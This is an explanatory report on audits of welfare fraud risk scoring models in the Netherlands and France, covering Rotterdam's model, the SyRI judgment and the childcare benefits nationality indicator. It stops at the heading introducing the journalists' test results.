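# Audits of welfare fraud risk scoring: why oversight failed and what this teaches about evaluating AI

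## How welfare fraud risk scoring works and who is meant to check it

Welfare fraud risk scoring uses a statistical model to choose which benefit recipients an agency will investigate. Benefit agencies base payments mostly on what people declare about their income, household and housing. Some of those declarations are wrong, and no agency has the staff to examine every file. France's family benefits funds, the Caf, pay 13.8 million households a month and have 700 inspectors for on-site checks, according to the Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). The model gives each person or claim a number, called a risk score, and the agency ranks the files by score so that inspectors can start with those most likely to contain mistakes.

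Since 2020, auditors, courts, regulators and journalists have examined welfare fraud risk scoring models in the Netherlands, Sweden, France and the United Kingdom. Several of the models selected migrants, women, young people or poor people far more often than others, and the agencies' own reviewers had let them run.

Fraud risk scoring can use very simple mathematics. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities used a scorecard that consisted of a spreadsheet and a script, and a high score often led to an unannounced home visit, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, scored more than 350,000 students between 2012 and 2023 with a simple set of rules. Those rules contributed to indirect discrimination, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), so discrimination can arise without machine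 learning.

All the models discussed here rank people for investigation. Systems that raised debts automatically, such as Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, failed in a different way. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, describes how MiDAS accused over 40,000 unemployment claimants of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015 with no official looking at the cases. The software spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, so someone who honestly reported a week without work appeared to be lying. Reviewers later checked about 22,000 of the findings and judged 93% of them wrong. A ranking model, by contrast, produces only a list, and an official still has to find something wrong with the claim. Much of the harm comes from who gets onto the list, which nobody can detect from a single case file.

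### From old investigations to a stopped payment

Rotterdam used a machine learning model from 2017 to 2021. Its workings are unusually well known because the city gave the model file and source code to Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, who analyzed the model in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*.

The city began with records of 12,707 past investigations. Each record contained 315 facts about a person, from age and gender to caseworkers' remarks on appearance, and a label, "yes fraud" or "no fraud". A training procedure used these records to build 500 decision trees, each a chain of at most nine questions that ends in a number. It built the trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones, then combined their numbers and scaled the result to a score between 0 and 1. Officials ran the model on the city's roughly 30,000 recipients and ranked them by score.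 The top tenth counted as high risk, and in an average year the city investigated about 1,000 people from the top of the list.

A risk-scoring model depends on whose records its developers choose to train it on. Rotterdam used records of people whom officials had picked for checks through tips, themed campaigns and random draws. Nobody knows the outcome for people who were never checked, a gap known as selective labels. The Caf instead trained its 2026 model on a control sample of 12,000 files that it had drawn at random and then examined.

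The other choice is which errors to look for. The French model is designed to find overpayments of at least €600 that last at least six months, which 18% of the sampled files contained. It is not designed to find underpayments, although a quarter of the money corrected by checks goes to claimants. The Caf's reason is that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments.

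The agency then decides which scores lead to an investigation. It can rank people by score and investigate those at the top, as Rotterdam did. This fixes the number of investigations, but some people will be investigated even if every score is low. It can instead set a threshold and investigate everyone who scores above it, so the number of investigations varies. Amsterdam tried this for new welfare applications and sent every application scoring above 0.56 to an investigator, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains.

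Agencies stress that a person takes over at this point. Rotterdam's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said that human consultants always assessed the people whom the model ranked as high risk and made the decision about their benefits. In France, the Caf call their model a decision aid. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report by the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, says that files selected with the algorithm must undergo a full check, and that the highest scores lead to an on-site check rather than a check of documents. Local managers have some choice over which of the listed households get an on-site check. Human judgement protects people against a wrong finding, but much less against the investigation itself, which has already happened by the time an official can clear anyone.

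### What an investigation costs someone who did nothing wrong

Investigators in Amsterdam may demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. In Rotterdam, investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes during some visits. Small errors there have led to reduced benefits, demands for large repayments and the loss of benefits altogether.

The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) shows how investigations affect people who have done nothing wrong. Rotterdam investigated Pepita Ceelie, who is 61 and chronically ill, in 2015 and again in 2021, and found no wrongdoing either time. The model had selected her for the second investigation, which lasted more than five months and required her to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. Imane, a mother of three whom the model ranked as high risk, brought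 the wrong bank statements to an interview a few weeks after surgery. The investigators suspended her benefits until she sent the right ones two days later. Oran fought for three years and through two court appeals before the city refunded €6,000.

Officials, not the model, picked Oran for investigation, as part of a selection of single men. An investigation burdens people whether an official or a model prompts it, and a risk score changes who bears that burden.

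In France, many people go through benefit checks that find nothing wrong. The health insurance funds mainly use a machine learning model to choose whom to check for top-up health cover, a means-tested scheme. Every such check begins with a request to the banks for twelve months of statements for the whole household. According to the Défenseur des droits, the French rights ombudsman, around 8% of the checks turn up an anomaly, so for roughly eleven households in twelve, officials read a year of bank records and found nothing. The ombudsman also claims that most people checked had committed neither fraud nor error, citing the family benefits branch's 49,000 findings of fraud in 2024 against 2.5 million checks by its staff. These figures support the claim about fraud but not the claim about error, because they leave out honest errors.

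Rotterdam argues that finding unreported changes early helps residents, because their debt grows the longer a change goes unnoticed. That is a good reason to look for incorrect claims early, but it applies only to people whose claims are incorrect, so it does not help Ceelie. Some people also do not experience a visit as an intrusion. The Défenseur cites the sociologist Hana Bouhired-Lacheraf, who found that some of the most vulnerable recipients prefer an inspector at home to a letter in official French.

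### Fraud and honest error

Systems named for fraud also cover a good deal that is not fraud. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) divides overpayments into fraud, claimant error and official error. Its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) defines fraud as a case where the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information or failed to report a change, could reasonably be expected to know that it mattered, and there was evidence of fraud "or a suspicion of fraudulent intent". Claimant error is the same lapse without evidence or suspicion of fraud, and official error is the agency's own mistake. For 2025-26, DWP estimated overpayments of £6.8 billion from fraud, £2.0 billion from claimant error and £1.1 billion from official error.

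The lines between these categories are open to dispute. In the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the head of the UK's public spending watchdog objects that the department blames claimants for not declaring income from other benefits, even though the department pays those benefits itself and can see them in its own records. The £6.8 billion also includes money from cases where nobody has proved dishonesty, because suspicion is enough for the first category.

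The Caf say that intent separates fraud from error and that nearly all their checks, including those the model prompts, look for errors. About 7% of the checks the model prompts end in a finding of fraud. Rotterdam's labels were less precise, since "yes fraud" could cover any "illegality", including a failure to report a change in finances or living arrangements. Gilman argues that before the pandemic most American welfare "fraud" was either honest mistakes under complicated rules or theft by insiders such as caseworkers.

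An "incorrect claim" here means one that is wrong because of either fraud or an honest mistake. If one in four of the claims a model flags is incorrect, the share that is fraudulent may be far lower. An agency that merges the two categories can present the one-in-four figure as the model's success rate at finding fraud.

### The measures, on one invented table

Suppose an agency pays 10,000 recipients, of whom 1,000 have incorrect claims. Its model refers 1,000 people for investigation, and 250 of them have incorrect claims.

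| | Incorrect claim | Correct claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Not referred | 750 | 8,250 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The *referral rate* is the share of a group that the model sends for investigation, in this example 1,000 of 10,000, or 10%. The *base rate* is the share of the group whose claims are incorrect, also 10% here. (For a real base rate, DWP's sample checks show that 21 in 100 claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, are overpaid.) *Precision* is the share of referred people whose claims turn out to be wrong, 250 of 1,000, or 25%. The *false discovery rate* is the share of referred people whose claims turn out to be correct, the remaining 75%.

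The *false positive rate* is the share of people with correct claims whom the model refers. It refers 750 of these 9,000 people, so the rate is 750/9,000, or 8.3%. Dividing the same 750 by all 10,000 recipients gives the *false positive share*, 7.5%. *Lift* compares the model with random selection. If the agency picked 1,000 recipients at random, about 100 would have incorrect claims. Of the 1,000 the model refers, 250 do, so its lift is 2.5.

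An agency could truthfully tell its minister that the model does not flag over nine in ten honest recipients, and a claimants' lawyer could tell a court that the model is wrong about three in four of the people it flags. Both figures are based on the same 750 honest recipients whom the model flagged. The table also includes 750 incorrect claims that the model missed, but in practice the agency would not know that number unless it also checked some people at random.

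The figures so far do not separate recipients by group. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 recipients are migrants, and that migrants account for 400 of the 1,000 referrals. Their referral rate is 20%, against 7.5% for everyone else, but the figures in the table are unchanged, so a reviewer who sees only overall performance cannot detect the difference. *Statistical parity* means that groups are referred at equal rates. Braun and colleagues write it as P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0), where d = 1 is a high-risk classification and G is group membership.

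A model can breach parity without being unfair. If migrants in the example had incorrect claims more often, perhaps because their incomes changed more from month to month, even a very good model would refer more of them. Braun and colleagues concede this, and add that a higher recorded rate of incorrect claims may itself reflect where investigators used to look. The other measures can also be compared between groups, and they can give conflicting results, as Amsterdam's officials later found.

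### Discrimination and proxies

In law, direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage without justification. French law bans both in social protection. It allows a difference in treatment only where the aim is legitimate and the means are necessary and appropriate.

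Rotterdam's model took gender as an input, so anyone reading its variable list could see the issue. A *proxy*, an input that stands in for a protected characteristic, is harder to spot. Language skill can be a proxy for ethnic origin, and the model had around 20 variables about language. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high risk on the basis of language is indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam pointed out that some Dutch-born residents also read and write poorly. This is true, but a proxy does not have to match origin perfectly, and the language variables still put migrants at a disadvantage.

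The Caf's working rule is to keep a sensitive variable only if the benefit regulations explain its link with overpayments. They removed gender, because no entitlement depends on it, and they removed the address but kept children's ages. They also removed nationality, even though the regulations do treat foreign nationals differently. The rule is sensible, but it applies to one variable at a time. Economic vulnerability is also a protected ground in French law, and the model covering the period before pre-filled income declarations gives a higher score to households on minimum income support and a lower one to those earning more than one and a half times the minimum wage. Whether that is justified depends on the test of necessity, which removing a variable does not settle. Amsterdam's designers used 15 inputs, none of them gender or ethnicity, but knew that some could still act as proxies.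 Finding out whether they do requires comparing outcomes across the groups.

### Who is meant to check

Six kinds of reviewer might make that comparison or force someone else to make it: the developer, the agency's internal reviewers, an audit office or inspectorate, the data protection regulator, the courts, and the press. They get involved in roughly that order. The early reviewers can see nearly everything, but they answer to the agency. Later reviewers are independent but see less, and they tend to start after thousands of people have already been scored.

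Developers can test a model before anyone uses it, and Amsterdam's developers built an extensive set of checks for this. Lawyers, privacy officers or an ethics board then review the model internally. The national fund that heads the Caf network set up an ethics committee in March 2025, and the committee discussed each stage of the new model's construction with the staff who built it.

Audit offices are outside the agency, but they usually examine its finances rather than its models. The National Audit Office has qualified the DWP's accounts for 38 years running over fraud and error. Financial scrutiny can push an agency towards more scoring. In 2023, for example, France's Court of Audit called for fuller use of data mining to detect fraud. An audit office can also examine the model itself, as Rotterdam's Court of Audit did. It warned of biased outcomes and criticised the city for never evaluating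 whether its algorithms did better than the human methods they replaced. The city paused the model in 2021.

A data protection regulator polices the use of personal data. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, Sweden's regulator stepped in from June 2025, only after a press investigation, over a model at the Social Insurance Agency, which then suspended it. Courts can go further and strike down a system's legal basis, as a Dutch court did in 2020 with SyRI, a scheme for linking government data to find possible fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argues that the ruling is important but that its immediate effects are limited, because the judges considered only the circumstances of that case.

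That leaves much of the checking to journalists and academics, but *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations of deployed systems exist. Braun and colleagues needed nearly two years to get their material, and of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them that level of access. In Sweden, the welfare agency turned the journalists down. Amnesty International reports that they still obtained figures on the outcomes of investigations, but only because the Inspectorate for Social Security had once asked for the same data.

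## Two Dutch rulings of 2020: the SyRI judgment and the childcare benefits finding

In 2020 a court and a regulator in the Netherlands each ruled against a government system for finding benefit fraud, working from very different evidence. The Hague District Court judged SyRI, the national scheme for linking government data, without seeing its risk model, because the state would not show it. The court found that the law behind SyRI had too few safeguards, but did not decide whether SyRI discriminated. The Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), which could demand documents, question staff and inspect the computer systems, investigated the department of the tax authority that pays childcare benefits. The regulator found that the tax authority had discriminated by nationality.

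### SyRI: a model the judges never saw

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") combined files that public bodies already held. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could form an alliance and ask the Minister of Social Affairs to link their records for a project. The judgment of 5 February (The Hague District Court, 2020; English text ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878) lists 17 categories of data that the law allowed SyRI to use, including work, tax, housing, property, debts, pensions, education, fines, health insurance and whether a person had to follow a civic integration programme. The judges found it hard to think of any personal data that would not qualify.

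A government data agency first replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, then ran the linked file against the risk model. The state told the court that the model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rare ones, and that a total above a fixed cut-off counted as a potential hit. As an example of a discrepancy, it described a person who received social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance for married couples. The agency then re-identified the people behind the hits, and analysts at the inspectorate decided which of them warranted an investigation. The minister sent the alliance a risk report on each person selected, and the report could stay in a register for two years. Nobody had to tell these people about the reports, although they could ask.

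Officials mostly used SyRI on particular neighbourhoods. Between 2008 and 2014 they used it or its forerunners in 22 anti-fraud projects, and 19 of the 21 they completed targeted particular neighbourhoods. From 2015, with a specific law in place, they launched five more. Two of these covered the Afrikaander, Bloemhof and Hillesluis neighbourhoods of Rotterdam, and others covered parts of Capelle aan den IJssel and the Schalkwijk district of Haarlem. The state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

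The claimants, a group of civil rights organisations joined by a trade union federation, called SyRI a dragnet that used deep learning. The state replied that SyRI only compared existing records with a simple decision tree. The judges could not tell who was right, because the state had withheld both the risk model and its indicators. The state argued that people who knew the indicators could change their behaviour to avoid detection. Relying on ministers' statements to parliament, the court assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

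### From Article 8 to a breach

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if doing so has a proper basis in law, serves one of several listed aims and is necessary in a democratic society. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the court had to decide whether the interference was justified.

The court did not decide whether the law was clear and accessible enough. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing social need, citing the state's uncontested estimates, which included €153 million of social security fraud. The claimants objected that the SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court answered that European case law does not require a state to show beforehand that an instrument works. The court therefore did not need to know how often SyRI's risk reports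 were right, which an evaluator would want to know first.

The court found that SyRI did not strike a proportionate balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. Citing a European Court of Human Rights case about DNA records and fingerprints, it held that a state has a special responsibility for this balance when it applies new technology. Its main objection was that the SyRI legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The legislation did not set out which facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk, how the model worked or how the inspectorate had validated it. The state said the inspectorate had validated the model, but the court could not check this. Someone named in a risk report would struggle to contest it, and others whose data was processed could not find out whether the state had handled it properly.

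The SyRI judgment did not establish a right to see the model. The court objected to secrecy without "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight", which suggests that strong independent review might have been enough. It also rejected the claimants' request for an order to disclose the models used in two of the projects. The court said they could seek disclosure in the administrative courts, and that the unlawfulness of the legislation did not oblige the state to hand the models over.

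The judges also objected that no independent body checked a project before it began. Each participating body decided for itself whether the project needed its data, and no one reviewed the linked data as a whole. A steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The state had assessed the privacy risks when it made the law, but had not repeated the assessment for any of the five later projects.

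### What the court said about discrimination

The court identified only a risk of discrimination. The claimants argued that investigating only problem districts turns up more irregularities there, which then confirms the districts' reputation. This is the selective labels problem at the neighbourhood level. Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, supported the claimants in a brief to the court.

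The judges replied that using SyRI only in such districts was not necessarily disproportionate. But they accepted that a system using so much data and risk profiles might inadvertently make links based on bias related to a person's low socio-economic status or immigration background, for example. They could not assess whether the state had dealt with this risk, because they could not examine the indicators, the model or the analysts' method. The analysts checked for false positives by hand, but this did not satisfy the court because how they made the final selection was also secret.

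Privacy First, one of the claimants, writes that SyRI "had discriminatory and stigmatizing effects". The court made no such finding, though the claim may be true. Nobody in the case had compared referral rates between groups, and only the government could have done so.

The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. It left in place public bodies' more general power to exchange data to combat fraud, and it did not order the state to destroy the data it had collected. The state did not appeal, so the judgment is final. According to Privacy First, several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The American Society of International Law reports that Alston called the ruling a "clear victory".

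The judgment was a victory for those who wanted SyRI stopped. The judges held the secrecy against the state, which removed the advantage a government would otherwise gain by refusing to disclose a model. The drawbacks of this approach are that the state could in principle try again with better safeguards, and that residents of Hillesluis or Schalkwijk did not learn from the case whether the model had treated them fairly.

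### The childcare benefits model and its nationality indicator

Childcare benefit pays part of the cost of formal childcare for about 583,000 Dutch households. The tax authority's benefits department pays it in advance and later reclaims any overpayment. In 2013 the department began using a "risk classification model" to pick out doubtful applications before paying them. The department's director said the aim was to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments. Rotterdam later made a similar argument for its own model.

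The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its findings in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* ("the processing of the nationality of childcare benefit applicants"). The department trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, using several dozen indicators such as the distance between home and childcare. This produced a scorecard with points for each indicator. Each month the model used the scorecard to give applications a risk score between 0 and 1. Those with the highest scores went to a caseworker, who could not see which indicators had produced the score. Parents whose applications the model selected usually had to send in supporting documents and might wait longer for the money.

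One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. Non-Dutch applicants got a higher score, but this alone could not put anyone at the top of the list. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality as simply Dutch. Some press reports did not make this clear. The AP news agency's *Dutch watchdog* (2020) reported that the tax office had targeted people because they held double nationality. The risk model did not do that, though the department's fraud investigators did look up second nationalities.

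In an extract from the May 2018 scorecard, one value of the nationality variable scores 8 points, as do missing and unknown entries, while the other value scores minus 1. The extract leaves out the points for the other indicators, so readers cannot tell how much the nine-point gap mattered.

The Minister of Finance later explained that the department had included the nationality indicator because of the results of its earlier checks. Those results may partly reflect whom inspectors had chosen to check. The department dropped the indicator in October 2018, after it failed the developers' test for whether an input was useful. The department said that nationality no longer helped to predict errors because public information and the application form had improved.

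### How the regulator got the records

The regulator would have reached the wrong conclusion if it had relied on the tax authority's written answers. In April 2017 it received a tip that the benefits department kept lists of applicants' second nationalities and might be using nationality to decide whom to check. The regulator asked the tax authority, whose director-general replied in July 2017 that the department had no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks.

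In April 2019 the director of the benefits department conceded that the first statement was incorrect and the second incomplete. That month, investigators visited the department's office in Utrecht, took statements from staff, inspected the systems and demanded documents. They obtained eight scorecards from March 2016 to April 2019, and the nationality indicator appeared in them.

The investigators could examine only the records the department had kept, and it had not documented the model's training before March 2016. The finding of discrimination therefore covers March 2016 to October 2018, although the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. In another part of the investigation, the regulator asked for monthly counts of applications by nationality. An employee had deleted them, citing data protection rules, and only one set was found, in an employee's own files.

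### Why the indicator was discriminatory

The regulator based its finding of discrimination on four points. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were in comparable positions, and the model distinguished between them. The distinction disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants, because a higher score made a manual check more likely. The tax authority had no reasonable and objective justification for the distinction.

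Nationality matters for childcare benefit because a foreign applicant must be living in the Netherlands lawfully, and the regulator accepted that the department could use nationality to decide whether someone was entitled. But the indicator did not measure entitlement. A French parent registered with a Dutch municipality and a parent from outside the EU with a valid residence permit both met the residence condition, yet both got the same extra points as someone who did not. The department could have combined nationality with registration or residence status, which would have predicted entitlement better and affected fewer people who had done nothing wrong.

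The regulator based this reasoning on the model's design. In its discussion of disadvantage, it gives no referral rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and no figures for how often each group's selected applications turned out to be incorrect. It did not need them, because the scorecard explicitly gave foreigners a worse score. If the model had used a proxy for nationality instead, reading the scorecard would not have been enough to show the disadvantage.

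### Nationality or race?

The regulator and Amnesty disagree about what kind of discrimination this was. The regulator found discrimination by nationality but held that the evidence did not show racial discrimination. It could not establish that the department had meant to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that effect.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) argues that the model amounted to racial profiling. Amnesty says that using nationality to look for possible fraudsters reveals an assumption that people of some nationalities are more likely to cheat, and treats people differently by ethnicity. It adds that the harsh rules did the most harm to people with low incomes, who often belonged to ethnic minorities and so faced several kinds of disadvantage at once.

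Amnesty based its account of the model on the regulator's own report and parliamentary papers, so the dispute is mainly about how to interpret the same facts. The indicator is a poor proxy for ethnic origin, since it raised the score of a German parent but not that of a Dutch parent of Moroccan descent. However, as with Rotterdam's language variables, a poor proxy can still discriminate indirectly, even if nobody intended it to. Figures on whom the model selected, broken down by origin, would do much to settle the dispute.

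### Searching by nationality

The department also used nationality, much more crudely, when it investigated organised fraud. In one case, officials found false deductions for gifts in the tax returns of some 120 to 150 people. The returns came from a single internet address at a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, and officials suspected that someone was exploiting these people. In January 2014 the benefits department responded by searching for everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit, which brought up 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. The regulator could not work out why a tip about 150 people had led to a search for every Ghanaian applicant. The department's own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse.

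A month later, two citizen numbers from an old fraud case became active again, and the department searched for all Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the previous seven months. It found 363, classed 246 of them as risky and decided to send them letters. The regulator called both searches extremely improper.

Nationality also appeared in all 213 fraud searches that the department's staff ran between May 2018 and February 2019, whether or not anyone had asked for it. The regulator found no evidence that this information had ever helped an investigation.

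### The fines

In November 2021 the regulator fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision imposing the fine, divides this into €750,000 for keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, €1 million for the indicator in the risk model and €1 million for the use of nationality in fraud investigations. The minister did not dispute the facts. The regulator set the first fine at the top of the normal range and used a higher category for the other two, because a public body had discriminated. It also counted the false statements of 2017 against the tax authority, since they had misled and delayed the investigators.

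A second fine, of €3.7 million, followed in April 2022 for a different system, the tax office's blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the office had treated gifts to mosques as a sign of possible fraud (DutchNews.nl, 2022). The finance ministry was to pay the fine to the treasury, so the money would stay within the state and any deterrent effect had to come from the publicity.

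### How much of the scandal came from the model

The childcare benefits scandal was much larger than the risk model, which is often its best-known part. Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to the algorithm. According to Amnesty, the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. A missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own contribution could lead to a demand for immediate payment of large sums. Some families lost their homes. The department also had to show that its fraud work recovered enough money to cover its costs, which rewarded it for reclaiming money whether or not the accusation was right. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

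A rough calculation suggests that the model selected only a minority of these parents. An employee told the regulator that the 100 highest-scoring applications went to caseworkers each month. If that held throughout the 31 months covered by the finding, the model selected about 3,100 applications for a manual check, some of them from Dutch parents. This figure is uncertain because the department gave the national ombudsman a different account, in which caseworkers in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and some below it, and because the calculation leaves out the years before March 2016. Still, the error would have to be large for the true number to reach tens of thousands.

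Many parents came under suspicion by another route. CAF, a team drawn from several branches of the tax authority, investigated childcare agencies and others it suspected of organising fraud, along with parents who used those agencies. These cases began with tips, for example from the police or a local health service. The tax authority told the regulator that the team sometimes looked up parents' risk scores to add to a tip but did not use the model to choose cases. If this is correct, the model could have made some parents look more suspicious after an investigation had begun, partly because of their nationality. The regulator examined how the department used nationality but did not trace individual accusations, so the size of this effect remains unknown.

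The best-known internal warning concerned a CAF case. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer in the benefits department, wrote a memo about parents who had used a childminding agency in Eindhoven and whose benefits the department had stopped. She concluded that the department had acted wrongly and advised it to compensate them, but managers did not follow her advice. The memo addressed the unlawful treatment of these parents, not the risk model or its nationality indicator, so managers could have followed its advice in full without changing the model.

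The other warnings were just as incomplete. In 2012 the regulator's predecessor had advised the government to stop recording the second nationalities of Dutch citizens. That would not have affected the indicator, which ignored second nationalities. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the department's approach as disproportionately harsh. Of the early warnings, the April 2017 tip came closest to the problem in the model, and the tax authority responded to it with a denial.

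In January 2021 the government announced a fixed sum in compensation for each victim. Amnesty International objected that this took no account of individual circumstances and offered no redress for discrimination. It called for separate compensation for parents whom the model had selected partly because they were not Dutch. To pay this, the government would have to identify those parents, but nationality was only one of several dozen indicators behind each score. Identifying them would mean recalculating the scores without nationality and checking which parents were no longer selected. The missing training records would make that difficult for the years before March 2016.

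## Rotterdam: a fairness test that was written and not used

Journalists tested Rotterdam's fraud model by changing one fact about each person in the data, running the model again and comparing the scores. Missing records would make this very difficult for the childcare benefits model. Braun and colleagues report in Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* that Rotterdam's model flagged women, parents, people with weak Dutch and people short of money more often than others. The city's source code already contained a script that could have detected some of these differences, but Rotterdam says it never used the script. The city also says that it ran similar tests and found similar bias, which is hard to reconcile with what officials told the public in 2021.

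### What the city built and how it judged it

Rotterdam began developing the model in August 2016 with the consulting firm Accenture and a local university of applied sciences. It took over the work in 2018, when Accenture's contract ended. Gemeente Rotterdam's report on the trial phase, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), sets out the project team's main choices. The team chose to predict whether a person was receiving more than they were entitled to, rather than whether they had committed deliberate fraud, because the records could not always show intent. A past investigation counted as a hit if the city had reclaimed money, or had ended or adjusted the benefit. As written, the rule did not distinguish between a benefit that officials had cut and one they had raised.

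The team was careful to remove one source of error. Its first data came from records as they stood after an investigation, and an early version of the model picked out recipients whose home was listed as Suriname or Breda. Investigators had probably entered those addresses after discovering that the recipients lived there. The team therefore rebuilt each record as it had stood before the investigation.

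It judged each version by its accuracy and its "hit rate", the precision among the highest scores. In a 2017 pilot, about 40% of the investigations of high scorers ended in a stopped benefit or a repayment demand, compared with 30% in a control group. The team concluded that the model was ready for large-scale use and could save about €2 million a year if the city based some 3,000 investigations on it. The city ultimately investigated about 1,000 people a year from the top of the model's list. Because the hit rate describes the list as a whole, the city could not tell from it what kinds of people were on the list.

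The version used in 2020 and 2021 had the 315 inputs and 500 decision trees described earlier. WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) counts 54 inputs that were caseworkers' own judgements, such as how well someone could influence others. Other inputs covered how long a person's last relationship had lasted, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sports.

The software turned any written comment into a 1 and an empty field into a 0, so a note that someone was eager to achieve results had the same effect as a note that they were not. The manual for caseworkers did not warn them that their notes would feed into a risk score. Caseworkers were less likely to comment on the attitude of people with poor Dutch, which made an empty field a weak proxy for language. For one of the profiles that the journalists tested, the missing comments slightly raised the score.

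Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that reviewers could have spotted the problems before the city used the model, by comparing its list of inputs with the history of Dutch welfare policy and its suspicion of single and migrant mothers. The list included the number of children, a mother's age when she first gave birth and the length of her current relationship, which would have given a reviewer reason to worry.

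But a list of inputs does not show which way each one moves the score, or how far. The city also calculated each input's relative importance, on a scale that set age, the strongest, at 100. Being a woman rated 9.9 and spoken Dutch only 3.8. A reviewer might have dismissed spoken Dutch as trivial, but it was one of around 20 language inputs that together had a large effect, which someone could measure only by running the model.

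### How journalists obtained the model

The journalists sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination*, 2023). Rotterdam sent them the source code used to build the model, the list of inputs, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. These allowed only a partial audit because the city had not released the training data (Lighthouse Reports, *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*). In autumn 2022, facing possible court action, the city also handed over the model file, which turns a person's data into a score.

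Rotterdam still refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page of charts showing how often each value of each input occurred. When the journalists looked at the code behind the page, they found the individual records. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident and reported the mistake to its privacy officer. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. The journalists restricted access to the data, consulted privacy experts and media lawyers, and decided to keep it until publication because they considered the analysis in the public interest. Rotterdam asked them to delete it.

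The accident mattered because charts show how common each trait is but not which traits occur together in the same person, and each tree in the model can combine up to nine facts. With the real records, the journalists could test the model on realistic combinations. Feathers, in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, calls the accident a stroke of luck and notes that six years passed between the model's launch and a full public account of how it worked.

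### Comparing real groups and copying the dataset

The journalists first compared real groups by running the training records through the model and treating the top tenth of scores as high risk, as the city's own code did. Under statistical parity between men and women, about 10% of each would have been in that tenth. A gap would show that the model flagged one group more often, but not why. For instance, women in the data might be younger than men, and the gap might come from age.

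To isolate a single trait, the journalists copied the whole dataset. They made everyone in one copy a man and everyone in the other a woman, left the other facts alone, and scored both copies. Each person was then compared only with an altered version of themselves. This tests a stricter condition, called controlled or conditional statistical parity:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

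This is the earlier parity formula with one condition added: C stands for all of a person's other characteristics, which stay the same.

Many inputs cannot sensibly be changed alone, since a person recorded as a parent, for example, must also have at least one child. The journalists found more than 130 such rules in the city's code and data, and changed the linked inputs together. For inputs counted in days, they tried particular values, such as 0, 10, 100 and 1,000, because the model's decision trees divide people at exact cut-offs. They also repeated the tests on artificial records that imitated the real ones, in case the model behaved unusually on the data used to train it, and got mostly similar results.

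Copying also has a weakness, because some of the altered records describe people who hardly exist, such as someone over 60 with a very young child. The model's score for such a person is weak evidence of how it treated real residents. Comparing real groups avoids this problem, so the two methods are most useful together.

### What the tests found

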